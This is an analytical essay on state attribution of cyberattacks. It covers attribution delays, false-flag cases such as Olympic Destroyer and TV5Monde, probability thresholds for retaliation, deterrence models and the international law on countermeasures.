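| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | June 2017, NSA and GCHQ, moderate confidence | 18 December 2017, United States and Britain |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | January 2018 at the latest, CIA | February 2018, Five Eyes |
| OPCW | 13 April 2018 | the same day | 4 October 2018, Dutch government |

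In the WannaCry case, two agencies identified a culprit within seven weeks, and their governments formally accused North Korea about six months later. Politics may not explain all of that delay, since the agencies had only moderate confidence in June and may well have spent the autumn raising it. The NotPetya date comes from a newspaper report about the CIA, so the agency may have reached its conclusion earlier. Still, in the WannaCry and OPCW cases, most of the delay came after a government suspected a culprit.

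### Is it mostly politics?

In the chapter *Time*, Clement Guitton argues that the usual focus on getting governments to attribute attacks faster, so that they can keep up with world events, is misleading because outside political circumstances matter more than the number of days that have passed. Faster forensics won't help if the moment is politically wrong for an accusation, which can be the case both after violent sabotage that has the public demanding a reaction and after a quiet theft of secrets.

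If he is right, the timing of accusations should visibly follow politics. As the previous section described, Lee found no such pattern in American attributions, and her two case studies suggested that the attributing agencies influenced the timing instead. Operation Ababil, an Iranian campaign, flooded the websites of American banks with traffic from the autumn of 2012. Officials were blaming Iran in the *New York Times* by January 2013, but prosecutors didn't charge anyone until March 2016. The accusation over Dragonfly 2.0, a Russian campaign against energy companies, came in March 2018 in a technical alert that told companies what to look for on their networks. Lee concludes that such organisational factors matter more than public discussion would suggest.

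This supports half of Guitton's argument. Investigators can't have spent the three years between the leak about Ababil and the charges discovering that Iran was involved, so elapsed time is a poor measure of technical difficulty. But prosecutors building a criminal case may explain the delay better than a minister waiting for the right diplomatic moment. An agency whose job is to warn companies works to a different schedule. Two case studies can't show which explanation is more common, and Guitton's "circumstances" are broad enough to explain nearly any delay in hindsight, so his claim is hard to refute.

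His advice also applies only to the public statement. The official with the hacked power company needs a reliable internal answer as soon as possible, even if her minister never discusses it publicly. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a crisis political events may move faster than the investigation, and that attribution gets worse with less time, so faster forensics would help her.

### Why the European Union is slower

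The EU adds another round of decisions to those of its members. Attribution remains a national power, so each of the 27 governments decides for itself whom to blame. SWP lists Sweden, the Netherlands, Estonia, Austria, France and Germany among the few that can attribute attacks and have the political will to share what they know. The EU's own intelligence analysts depend on intelligence from national services, which hesitate to share it because doing so reveals what they are able to see.

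A member state first proposes EU sanctions, and a working party of national officials examines the evidence with lawyers and the EU's analysts. The member states' ambassadors then decide whether the case needs further investigation, and the Council has to approve the sanctions unanimously. Those sanctioned can challenge the decision before the EU's court, so the evidence has to survive a legal test, which secret intelligence often can't.

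The Bundestag hack is the usual example of how long attribution takes. On 30 April 2015 somebody in the Left Party's parliamentary group apparently opened a link in a fake United Nations e-mail. By 6 May the intruders had reached up to 50 more systems, and they eventually took at least 16 gigabytes of data. In June the head of domestic intelligence, Hans-Georg Maaßen, suggested that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, and a year later he blamed the Russian state. In autumn 2018 the German government said the GRU was behind APT 28, with a probability "bordering on certainty". Chancellor Merkel spoke of hard evidence of Russian involvement in May 2020, and on 22 October 2020 the EU sanctioned two GRU officers and their unit.

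That is nearly five and a half years, but the EU caused only part of the delay. It had no cyber sanctions to impose until May 2019. The German investigation was also slow, and some of the police's evidence existed only because the same attackers later hacked the Democratic National Committee and American investigators published their findings. Only five months passed between Merkel's statement and the sanctions.

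NotPetya is a better test, because other governments had already accused Russia in February 2018. The EU sanctioned the GRU unit responsible in July 2020, 29 months later. It had no legal means to do this for the first 15 months, but the other 14 are harder to excuse. The comparison is still imperfect, because the earlier accusations were statements and the EU's response was a sanction. Legal action can be slow even in a single country, and the United States didn't indict GRU officers over NotPetya until October 2020.

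The EU can condemn a cyberattack quickly when a member state has already attributed it. The presidents of the European Council and the Commission, with the EU's foreign policy chief, condemned the OPCW operation on the day the Dutch announced it, but the sanctions took almost another two years. SWP recommends letting a qualified majority adopt cyber sanctions so that one reluctant government can't delay the others, although this wouldn't make national services more willing to share intelligence.

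### What private firms and AI tools can speed up

Private firms mostly speed up the early steps. Competition pushes them to publish detailed reports that other investigators can use, but these reports don't necessarily lead a government to make an accusation sooner. Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013. The US indicted five of the unit's officers 15 months later, and the indictment gave less forensic detail than Mandiant had. Firms can also expose a group that an agency would rather keep watching. After Mandiant's report, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160 days.

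Rid and Buchanan argued that no technical routine could fully automate attribution, because attribution depends on experience, teamwork and judgement. They were writing in 2014 and took almost all their evidence from published company reports, so their argument doesn't establish what AI tools can do now. Software might greatly shorten large, repetitive jobs such as reading millions of log entries, taking malware apart and comparing it with old samples, but it can't supply an intercept that nobody has made or persuade an ally to sign a statement.

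Faster forensics can therefore save no more time than the forensics takes. Suppose a case takes eight months, two of them for forensics. A tool that makes the forensics four times as fast saves six weeks, and the accusation still comes after six and a half months. The saving would matter much more to the official, who is waiting for the internal answer.

AI could also make the forensic steps harder. Comparison works because people reuse code, make characteristic mistakes and keep regular hours. An attacker who uses AI to write new code and flawless English for each target, at any time of day, would leave fewer recognisable patterns. An AI system used for analysis might also overstate how well weak clues match, so investigators need to test its conclusions as they would a junior colleague's.

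### Estimating how long a new case will take

It helps to make two estimates, one for when the government will privately have an answer and one for when it will announce it. These questions move them most:

1. Did anyone catch the intruders in the act, or was a friendly agency already watching them? If so, the private answer may take days, and nearly all of the public delay will come from release and coordination.
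2. Did the victim save logs and copies of its machines before cleaning up? If not, expect a slower and less certain reconstruction.
3. Do the tools or servers match earlier cases? A match can suggest a group within weeks. Without one, the private answer may depend on a new intelligence source, and nobody can put a date on that.
4. What does the accusation have to name? A state usually takes longer than a hacking group, and individuals whom prosecutors can charge may take years.
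5. How much damage was there? Serious damage brings more investigators and makes silence harder to keep up.
6. Would an announcement expose a source that the government still uses? If so, add months, and allow for the possibility that it never speaks.
7. Who has to agree? One agency can issue a technical alert fairly quickly. A joint accusation may take several months more, and for EU sanctions it is safer to allow a year or longer after the first government has spoken.

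## How long it takes to correct a wrong first suspicion

The first private attribution an official receives may be wrong. Delay keeps her government from punishing the wrong country only if someone finds the mistake before the government acts. She therefore has to compare how long it takes to correct a wrong suspicion with how long her government takes to respond.

Three well-known mistakes allow that comparison, and a 2026 intrusion in Japan provides an example of a suspicion that is still unresolved. Most of the dates below are when a correction became public. Investigators often change their minds earlier, so the day counts are closer to upper limits than to exact measurements.

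### Iraq and the three teenagers

In February 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders collecting sensitive data from military networks. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the department's investigation, called Solar Sunrise, initially blamed Iraq.

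Iraq's motive and the timing made the suspicion reasonable, but the evidence was almost entirely circumstantial. An internet address in Abu Dhabi identifies the last computer the traffic passed through, which anyone in the world could have been using as a relay.

The intruders turned out to be three teenagers, two in northern California and one in Israel. Investigators found them by tracing the connections back past the relay, using court orders and help from internet providers. The FBI searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the first alarms, and Israeli police arrested the third, Ehud Tenenbaum, on 18 March. Agents need a suspect before they can get a search warrant, so Iraq had probably become a less likely suspect some days before the searches.

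Baliga and colleagues report that by then the United States had acted on the suspicion by sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi. They don't describe the team's orders. The team was heading for a relay, and none of the intruders was there.

A much larger force was also nearby. The Government of Canada's *Operation DESERT THUNDER I and II* dates the start of the coalition's build-up against Iraq to 24 January and Iraq's agreement with Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, to 23 February. The FBI's searches came two days after that agreement, so the wrong suspicion may have lasted through much of the period when the coalition might have bombed Iraq. Any bombing would have been about the inspections, but a supposed Iraqi attack on the Pentagon's networks would have been one more argument for it.

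### Two borrowed identities

The teenagers implicated Iraq by accident, by taking a route that happened to look suspicious that month. In the next two cases, the attackers deliberately chose someone else for investigators to blame.

On the evening of 8 April 2015, intruders knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and took over its website and social media accounts. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and posted propaganda for Islamic State. The attack came three months after the *Charlie Hebdo* murders, while French aircraft were bombing Islamic State in Iraq. Paris prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation the next day.

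The French magazine *L'Express* reported on 9 June, 62 days after the attack, that investigators now suspected Russian hackers. The security company FireEye had noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website was in the same block of internet addresses as servers belonging to APT 28, the group behind the Bundestag hack. The website also used a name server and a registrar that APT 28 had used before. Davis and colleagues treat the episode as a case study in false flags.

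The evidence was weaker than the headlines suggested. Another company, Trend Micro, had found signs of APT 28's malware at TV5Monde but was careful not to conclude that the same group had carried out the sabotage, since two groups can be inside the same network. A better suspect had emerged publicly within two months, but France formally blamed the GRU only in April 2025, ten years after the attack.

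There is no public sign that France prepared to retaliate for the hack during those two months. It was already at war with the supposed culprit, which may have made a separate response seem unnecessary. A false identity that pointed to a country at peace with France would have been a harder test of whether France would hold off on retaliating.

Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer hit the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It disabled computers by deleting data they needed to restart. Within days, some security analysts noticed similarities to the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, while others saw traces of Chinese or Russian groups. No government seems to have publicly accused North Korea, so the wrong suspicion came mainly from private analysts and the press.

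American officials told the *Washington Post* on 24 February, 15 days after the attack, that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make it look like North Korea's work. They published no evidence. Kaspersky published evidence that the North Korean link was faked on 8 March, day 27. It had examined the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program and that records which versions of the tools built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware, but the rest of the program contained features that the old tools listed in the header couldn't have produced, which showed that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware.

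Kaspersky's finding discredited that clue against North Korea but did not establish who had planted it. The United States charged the GRU officers in October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, in an indictment that also covered NotPetya. A government that only wanted to avoid retaliating against the wrong country could have stopped suspecting North Korea long before it could prove Russia's guilt.

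Baliga and colleagues count the 2016 DNC hack as another case that was first attributed to the wrong party, the supposed Romanian Guccifer 2.0. The dates don't really support that, because CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russian intelligence on 14 June 2016, the day before Guccifer 2.0 appeared. Suspicion had already fallen on Russia, so the persona mostly served people who wanted a reason to doubt Russia's role. In the TV5Monde attack, by contrast, the CyberCaliphate name was there from the start, before anybody had an alternative.

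### What overturned the suspicions

In all three cases, investigators corrected the mistake by examining evidence rather than just by waiting. FBI agents traced connections, FireEye compared a website's registration and hosting with its own records, and Kaspersky tested whether a clue was consistent with the program that contained it.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the official has two suspects. Before seeing any forensic evidence, she thinks it 75% likely that country A broke into the power company and 25% likely that country B did. Her engineers then find a piece of code typical of A. It turns up in 80% of A's real operations, and B plants it in 20% of its own. The probabilities change as follows:

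A: 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60  
B: 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

Country A's share is 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%. If she waits a month and nobody does any more work, the share stays at 92%. She may feel calmer, but if Country B carried out the attack, she is still just as wrong.

Suppose instead that she has the code tested for forgery, and the test detects half of all forgeries but wrongly flags 1% of genuine code. If it finds a forgery, A's figure falls to 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 and B's to 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. Country B is now the more likely culprit, at 81%, because A has little reason to forge its own signature. If the test finds nothing, A's share rises only to 96%, because the test misses half of all forgeries.

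Finding more of a suspected group's code wouldn't help an analyst much, because an attacker who plants one piece can plant five. The analyst should ask whether, if one clue were false, the others would be false too.

Her 75% is also somewhat doubtful, because it comes from A's reputation. Baliga and colleagues find in their model that attackers are more likely to imitate a rival that is aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. North Korea fitted both descriptions in 2018, because it had a long record and security companies had published a lot about its tools. Those publications helped analysts recognise the tools and presumably helped the GRU copy them.

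Time can help, because some evidence appears only when intruders come back, reuse a server or attack somebody with better logs. But investigators have to be ready to collect it. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found an intruder in the laboratory's computers. He left the intruder's access open and, as Davis and colleagues recount, worked for months with telephone companies and with American and West German law enforcement before they identified the hackers. At one point the intruder wasn't staying connected long enough for a trace, so Stoll filled a directory with invented military documents to keep him reading.

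The power company's engineers have already evicted the intruder. That was surely right for a network that supplies electricity, but it ended the chance to watch him. Investigators will have to rely more on saved logs, evidence from other victims and intelligence.

### Whether the correction came in time

| Case | Wrong suspect | Who suspected it | Time to correction | Action against the wrong suspect |
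|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Iraq | US Defense Department | about 3 weeks, to the FBI's searches | strike team sent to Abu Dhabi |
| TV5Monde | Islamic State supporters | French prosecutors, press | 62 days, to press reports | terrorism investigation, no known retaliation |
| Olympic Destroyer | North Korea | some security analysts, press | 15 days to a leak, 27 to published evidence | none known |

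These corrections were quick compared with sanctions and indictments. The EU sanctioned the GRU unit behind NotPetya 37 months after the attack, which is long enough for an investigation to make and correct several mistakes. If the official's minister is considering sanctions, the process is usually slow enough to give her investigators a fair chance of finding a similar error.

Military retaliation can be much faster. The United States bombed Libya ten days after the bombing of a Berlin nightclub on 5 April 1986, and fired missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan 13 days after the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa on 7 August 1998. A government moving at that speed would have struck before the public correction in all three hacking cases. The comparison is harsh, because those bombings killed people and none of the three hacks did. But an attack on a power grid might also kill people,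 and the government would then respond faster, though the forensics might not be any quicker.

Solar Sunrise also shows that a response may need hardly any preparation, since the forces were already in the Gulf for another reason. During a crisis, a strike can follow a suspicion as soon as the order is given, and an unexplained intrusion also looks most like the enemy's work then.

Three cases can't establish a typical correction time. They also can't show how often first suspicions are wrong, because they include only the errors that somebody found. A false flag that fooled everyone would be recorded as a correct attribution, so nobody knows how many there are. To calculate an error rate, an analyst would need that number and the number of first suspicions that governments dropped without telling anyone, which nobody outside the agencies has.

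The day counts have the same problem, because an error that takes twenty years to correct won't be on a list drawn up after ten. Open cases are missing from the averages for attribution delay in the same way. Corrections as a whole, including those still to come, probably take longer than 15 to 62 days. The value of waiting to the official depends on its drawbacks as well as on these dates.

### GMO, an open case

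GMO Internet Group is a Japanese company that sells domain names, hosting and other internet services. On 5 August 2026 an intruder got into a server for a service its customers use to trade currencies. According to The Straits Times' *Cyberattack-hit GMO left system vulnerable for over 2 years, says CEO* (2026), the company did not learn of the intrusion until 20 October, the day after a customer asked about suspicious transactions. It consulted the Tokyo police on 22 October. A hacker demanded a million dollars and, on 27 October, published some customer information.

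The suspicion of North Korea became public on 1 November, 12 days after GMO discovered the intrusion. The news agency Kyodo first reported it, and The Straits Times carried the report in English as *North Korea-linked hacking group likely behind GMO cyberattack*. Kyodo's sources said that GMO's own analysis of the malware and other traces pointed to a North Korea-linked group. Kyodo and security experts also examined the website where the hacker claimed responsibility. Five internet addresses used to visit the site immediately after it went online matched ones a North Korean group had used before.

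Other traces pointed to other countries. The hacker had obtained the site's domain from an American company on 1 September, the files carried a US time zone, and the operating system was in English. A program for logging visitors contained Japanese text and appeared to be partly written by AI. The hacker had made some of the posted files with software popular in China, and one victim received e-mails from someone with a Russian-sounding name who claimed to be the attacker. Cybersecurity sources told Kyodo that the mixture might be a false flag.

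They seem to mean that a North Korean group scattered foreign traces to hide itself. But an impostor could also have used the five matching addresses to look North Korean, as the GRU did with North Korean addresses in 2018. The malware could be stronger evidence if the resemblance lies in rare code. UDN's *又是北韓？*, a Taiwanese summary of Kyodo's reporting, says that GMO had also examined records of traffic to the service, which may help distinguish the intruder from later visitors to the website.

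It isn't clear how firmly GMO itself suspects North Korea. According to *日本金融服务网GMO疑遭朝鲜黑客入侵*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, executives said at the company's press conference on 2 November that the leads pointed to North Korea. Kyodo's account of the press conference says the company did not elaborate on the matter.

A website that invited victims of the attack to share information looks like a more useful lead than the language settings. Somebody registered it on 19 October, two days before GMO disclosed the attack. Experts found that its design was nearly identical to that of the site claiming responsibility, and that the two sites shared some code. Whoever registered it knew about the intrusion when hardly anyone else did, so its payment and access records could lead to the attacker, whatever country he was imitating. Getting those records would require active work much like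 the tracing in Solar Sunrise, possibly with foreign help.

The police have the staff to try it, with some 70 investigators on the case by 2 November. On 6 November, Jiji Press' *Japan Police Agency Launches Nationwide Data Breach Probe HQ* reported that the national agency had set up a dedicated headquarters with the Tokyo police, and that its cyber unit would contribute its experience of working with foreign authorities. That was only 17 days after the breach was discovered. The false identity in the TV5Monde attack lasted more than three times as long, so the lack of a correction by 6 November was no evidence that the suspicion was right.

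American investigators accused North Korea much faster in another case at about the same time. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed on 30 October that hackers had stolen more than $6 billion. Within four days the FBI publicly blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group which it also blamed for a large theft the year before, according to the Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack* (2026). President Trump, asked about the case at a Halloween party, said "We don't know if it's North Korea." The FBI may well be right, and speed helps when investigators are trying to freeze stolen money. But if it is wrong, it will have to retract a public accusation, which the Japanese police would not have had to do if they had dropped a suspect.

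## Deciding whether to wait or retaliate

By the second week, the official has a suspect and some evidence, and her minister is impatient. How sure she needs to be before her government retaliates depends on how much it would gain by punishing the right country and lose by punishing the wrong one.

### The threshold for retaliating

Let B be the benefit of punishing the guilty party and C the cost of punishing an innocent one. C includes whatever the innocent country does in return, the embarrassment of having to apologise, and the fact that the real culprit goes free. If the suspect is guilty with probability p, retaliation is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. Retaliation is therefore the better choice if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

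p > C / (B + C)

When the benefit of retaliating correctly (B) equals the harm of retaliating by mistake (C), the threshold for confidence in the attribution is 0.50. It rises to 0.80 if the harm is four times the benefit, and to 0.95 if it is nineteen times the benefit. A mistaken diplomatic protest does little harm, so it needs far less proof than an air strike.

In this invented example, C is four times B, so the threshold is 0.80. Before looking at the forensic evidence, the official gives a rival state a probability of 0.6, another state 0.3, and an unlisted actor 0.1. The unlisted actor is anyone she hasn't thought of, such as the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise or a rogue AI. Her engineers then find malware that she would expect in 60% of the rival's intrusions but only 20% of anyone else's. She updates the probabilities the same way as in the earlier two-suspect calculation.

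| Suspect | Before the evidence | Likelihood of the evidence | After the evidence | After, if the unlisted actor imitates the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Another state | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| Unlisted actor | 0.10 | 0.20 (0.60 if imitating) | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The rival's probability is 0.36 / 0.44, or 0.82, which is just above the threshold. If the unlisted actor imitates the rival, so that its intrusions look like the rival's 60% of the time, the rival's probability falls to 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75, and she should hold off. It falls below the threshold whenever the unlisted actor's intrusions look like the rival's more than 30% of the time. If she had left out the unlisted actor, she would have put the rival at 0.86.

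The likelihoods are judgements, and a crisis can distort them. In August 1964, two days after the North Vietnamese navy attacked an American destroyer, ambiguous signs of a second attack led President Johnson to seek the resolution he used to justify escalating the war. The second attack probably never happened. Axelrod (2022) uses the episode in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* to warn that people in a conflict tend to read ambiguous information as further hostility. He thinks the danger is especially great after a cyberattack, because its extent and source can be hard to determine quickly. If fear of the rival leads the official to use a likelihood of 0.6 when the true figure is 0.4, her 0.82 should also have been 0.75.

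### When waiting pays

If the probability is above the threshold, retaliating is better than never retaliating, but retaliating next month may still be better than retaliating today.

Waiting can reduce B, the benefit of successful retaliation. Baliga and colleagues write that successful retaliation can disrupt an ongoing attack, build a reputation that prevents future attacks, and satisfy a taste for vengeance. These benefits probably fade at different speeds. Because the intruder is already out of the power company's network, there may be nothing left to disrupt there. A reputation for punishing attackers could survive a slow response. How long people keep wanting revenge is an empirical question.

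If a month's delay halves B overall, the threshold rises to C / (0.5B + C), or 0.89, and 0.82 is no longer enough.

Even so, it is usually better to wait. If B is 1 and C is 4, retaliating today at a probability of 0.82 is worth only 0.09 on average, because the expected gain barely exceeds the expected loss from a mistake. If investigators were certain to identify the culprit within the month, the official could wait and retaliate against the rival only if it was guilty. Waiting would then be worth 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.41, more than four times as much, even though the benefit would have halved.

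Investigators are rarely certain to succeed, but in this example waiting is still the better choice if they have more than about a 22% chance of settling the case within the month. If they have no chance, waiting gains nothing, because at the end of the month her confidence would still be 0.82 and the threshold would be 0.89. The value of waiting therefore depends mostly on what the investigators expect to learn and by when, so she should ask them before she advises the minister.

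The example also assumes that the culprit does no further damage during the month. If he is inside other power companies and retaliation would stop him, the expected damage counts against waiting. But if engineers can evict him without knowing who he is, that damage is a reason to warn the other companies immediately rather than to guess at a culprit.

### Why better attribution can invite attacks

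The official's calculation begins after the attack, but Baliga and colleagues built a model that also includes the attacker's decision. It has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it strikes if the gain exceeds the added risk of punishment. The defender then sees a signal representing all the available evidence. The signal may raise a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

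The defender uses the same threshold rule as the official to decide whether to retaliate. In the model, B and C add up to 1, so the threshold is 1 − B. The model also assumes that the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and retaliate, and that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is.

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because the defender can then take each remaining alarm more seriously. Detecting more attacks also always strengthens it if the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected ones, or if its ability to tell attackers apart doesn't change. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to attribute it to the attacker, because misattributed attacks weaken the evidence against everyone else.

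Other improvements lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any signal that points to Saudi Arabia is completely reliable. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the signals from them point to Saudi Arabia. It can no longer trust signals that point to Saudi Arabia, so it stops acting on them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. This in turn makes signals that point to Israel less reliable. After such a signal, Iran is now only 67% sure that Israel attacked, down from 76%. That is below the threshold, so Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

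A defender can also aim for too much certainty. Suppose the United States retaliates for some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, although a few are false alarms. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. The United States now always retaliates when it finds the snippet. But when an apparent attack lacks the snippet, American officials are more doubtful than before, and they retaliate a third of the time instead of two thirds. North Korea's overall risk of being punished for an attack falls from 50% to about 42%, and it attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%.

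An official in the middle of a case still has reason to keep investigating. Baliga and colleagues point out that, for any given rate of attacks, extra information can only make retaliation more accurate. But if attackers learn before they strike that a government has come to expect perfect proof, they can hope to escape punishment whenever the evidence is good but not perfect.

One remedy is for a government to commit in advance to a retaliation policy. In the model, a defender who can do this retaliates more after at least some signals, and each attacker attacks less or the same amount. But the defender shouldn't retaliate more after every signal. In another example, its rate of retaliation rises from a half to three quarters after strong evidence, but falls from a half to zero after ambiguous evidence. Baliga and colleagues therefore see a problem with Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's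 proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, because a server's location is weak evidence.

Baliga and colleagues also find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always improves deterrence in the model, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because attackers know that an unsure defender will be tempted to use the milder weapon. Once an attack has happened, though, a mild option helps the official respond without risking a terrible mistake. The result about destructive weapons is also limited because, as they acknowledge, their model leaves out some objections to nuclear retaliation, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

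### How a third party can undermine peace

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. Blame can include a counterattack. Some attackers are not vulnerable to blame, perhaps because nobody can definitively trace the attack to them or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. A knowledgeable victim knows whether its attacker is vulnerable, while any other victim has to guess.

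A victim who is guessing should blame the attacker if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

Here g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the loss from doing nothing. If n is zero, this has the same form as the official's threshold, with vulnerability in place of guilt.

She can add n, the harm from not retaliating, to her own rule. If public anger makes that harm as large as the benefit of successful retaliation, her threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.60. She should then retaliate even at a probability of 0.75, which leaves a one in four chance of punishing an innocent country. A government can lower n without new evidence, for instance by explaining to the public why the investigation takes time.

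In the blame game, an attacker holds back only if it is vulnerable and would lose more from blame than it would gain by attacking. If the victim seems too unsure to accuse anyone on a guess, the attacker holds back only if it also thinks the victim is likely enough to know. For example, if the attacker would lose four times as much from blame as it would gain by attacking, that probability must be above 25%. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, so better attribution alone won't deter it.

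Suppose that the official's country and its rival are at peace because each meets these conditions. A criminal gang then damages the power grid, and she believes that the rival did it. If she is also confident that the rival is vulnerable, her government strikes back. The rival, which did nothing to provoke the attack, then has to decide whether to retaliate. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a third party or an accident can undermine peace when the conditions for both decisions are right. The sequence stops if the official doubts her evidence or the rival decides that it has too much to lose.

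This is a plausible account of how such a conflict might start, but the model can't show how likely it is. The gang isn't one of the players, so the model doesn't cover when it would strike or whom it would imitate. Edwards and colleagues also exclude cases where a victim knowingly blames an innocent party. Axelrod, a co-author, later warned that because attribution is so difficult, third parties who want a conflict to continue can spoil attempts to end it.

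Better attribution by both sides could make peace more stable. If only one side improves, the other may expect to be attacked anyway and strike first.

Baliga and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that poor attribution might occasionally stop a conflict from spreading. If a government secretly retaliates against the wrong country, that country might not strike back because it can't tell who attacked it. This wouldn't help if the government had announced its retaliation, since the country would then know who was responsible.

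In both models, the victim gets all its evidence at once and makes a single decision, so it can't choose to wait. Baliga and colleagues note that their model also fits a world where opportunities to attack arise at random times, but this affects when attacks happen, not how long an investigation takes. Edwards and colleagues include future consequences only as part of the cost of blame. Neither model includes evidence that improves over time, a benefit that shrinks with delay, or an attacker who continues during the investigation. The models therefore can't show whether delay restrains retaliation, or how much an unidentified attacker gains from the delay.

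### How long self-defence remains available

The law also sets time limits, though they are vague. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Most lawyers reserve that term for operations with effects like those of a serious conventional attack, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can qualify. An intruder who broke into a power company's network without disrupting the electricity supply has probably not carried out an armed attack under either view. In that case, the targeted state could respond in other ways, but not with force.

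Lawyers disagree about how soon a country would have to respond to a cyberattack that caused a deadly blackout. On the stricter view, immediacy is a separate condition for self-defence, and force used long after an attack is an unlawful reprisal. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave this view some support in 1986, when it rejected the United States' claim that it had acted against Nicaragua to defend El Salvador. The court did so partly because the American measures began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the main rebel offensive.

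Others treat timing as part of deciding whether force is necessary, which allows time for a slow investigation. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of cyber operations by a group of legal experts, requires immediacy but takes account of the time a victim needs to identify the attacker and prepare a response. States have often taken that time. Britain needed weeks to get its forces to the Falklands in 1982, and the United States began its war in Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

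The flexible view seems more workable for cyberattacks, because a strict deadline would reward attackers for hiding well and push victims to strike before they were sure. But a government's time is still limited, because self-defence is supposed to stop an attack or prevent the next one. If a government identifies the culprit three years later and has no reason to expect another attack, bombing the culprit would be punishment rather than self-defence, however good the evidence is.

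The standard of proof is also unsettled. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) finds some support for requiring "clear and convincing" evidence before a state uses force in self-defence, meaning that the claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. American officials have used similar language to justify several strikes, and in October 2001 the United States told the Security Council that it had "clear and compelling information" about al-Qaeda's role in the September 11 attacks. But the International Court of Justice has never plainly adopted this standard for self-defence. In 2003 one of its judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the court for not explaining what standard it had applied in a case that depended heavily on evidence.

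### The rules for countermeasures

Governments need a special legal justification for a countermeasure, such as disrupting a foreign government's servers in a way that would otherwise break international law, but not for a merely unfriendly response, such as expelling diplomats or making a protest. GCSP (2025), a study by Chinese and European experts, accepts that the law on countermeasures generally applies in cyberspace, but notes the worry that powerful states may use countermeasures as a pretext.

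A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state stop its wrongful act or repair the harm, so revenge isn't a lawful purpose. The timing differs from self-defence because a government has no fixed deadline to act, and an unrepaired wrong can still justify a countermeasure much later. But the justification ends once the culprit has stopped and made full reparation. A countermeasure must also be proportionate, stay below the use of force, and be temporary and as reversible as possible. Reversibility also helps an unsure government, because it reduces C and therefore the threshold.

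Before acting, the injured state is normally supposed to demand that the other state stop and make reparation, announce that it will take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. In the official's case, these steps might take days or weeks. They would give a wrongly accused country a chance to show that somebody had forged the evidence.

States disagree about how far these duties apply to cyber operations. Austria requires both a demand and notice but recognises that urgent countermeasures may not need the notice, according to its position as reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. The Czech Republic takes a similar view but also requires an offer to negotiate, according to its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research institute's collection of national policies. It adds that, because attackers can fake their identity, a state may take countermeasures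 only if it can attribute the operation, so urgency doesn't remove the need for attribution.

Britain goes further than the exception for urgency, saying that it isn't always obliged to warn a state before responding to a covert intrusion, since a warning might expose highly sensitive capabilities. Israel agrees that there is no absolute duty to give notice, and attributes the same position to the United States. Israel argues that notice suits fields such as trade, where the accused state can reconsider without making the countermeasure useless. An attacker who knows that a cyber operation is coming can disconnect the target or move its tools. This is a good practical argument, but skipping notice also removes one of the few chances an innocent country has to object before it is harmed.

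A government that has been attacked may want an ally with better cyber forces to act for it. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) concludes that states which haven't been injured themselves may not take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, though they may help it take its own. Estonia has argued since 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures too. If Estonia is right, a victim may not have to build its own capability before responding, but several governments could act on the same mistaken attribution.

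A state that retaliates against the wrong country takes a legal risk. Countermeasures are lawful only against the state that committed the original wrong. CCDCOE explains that a government that acts on an unfounded assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. It might owe reparation, and the country it hit might be entitled to take countermeasures of its own. Acting quickly and secretly does not remove that risk, though better evidence reduces it. C is therefore larger for a hasty government, especially if its measure is hard to reverse.

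### Whether a government must publish its evidence

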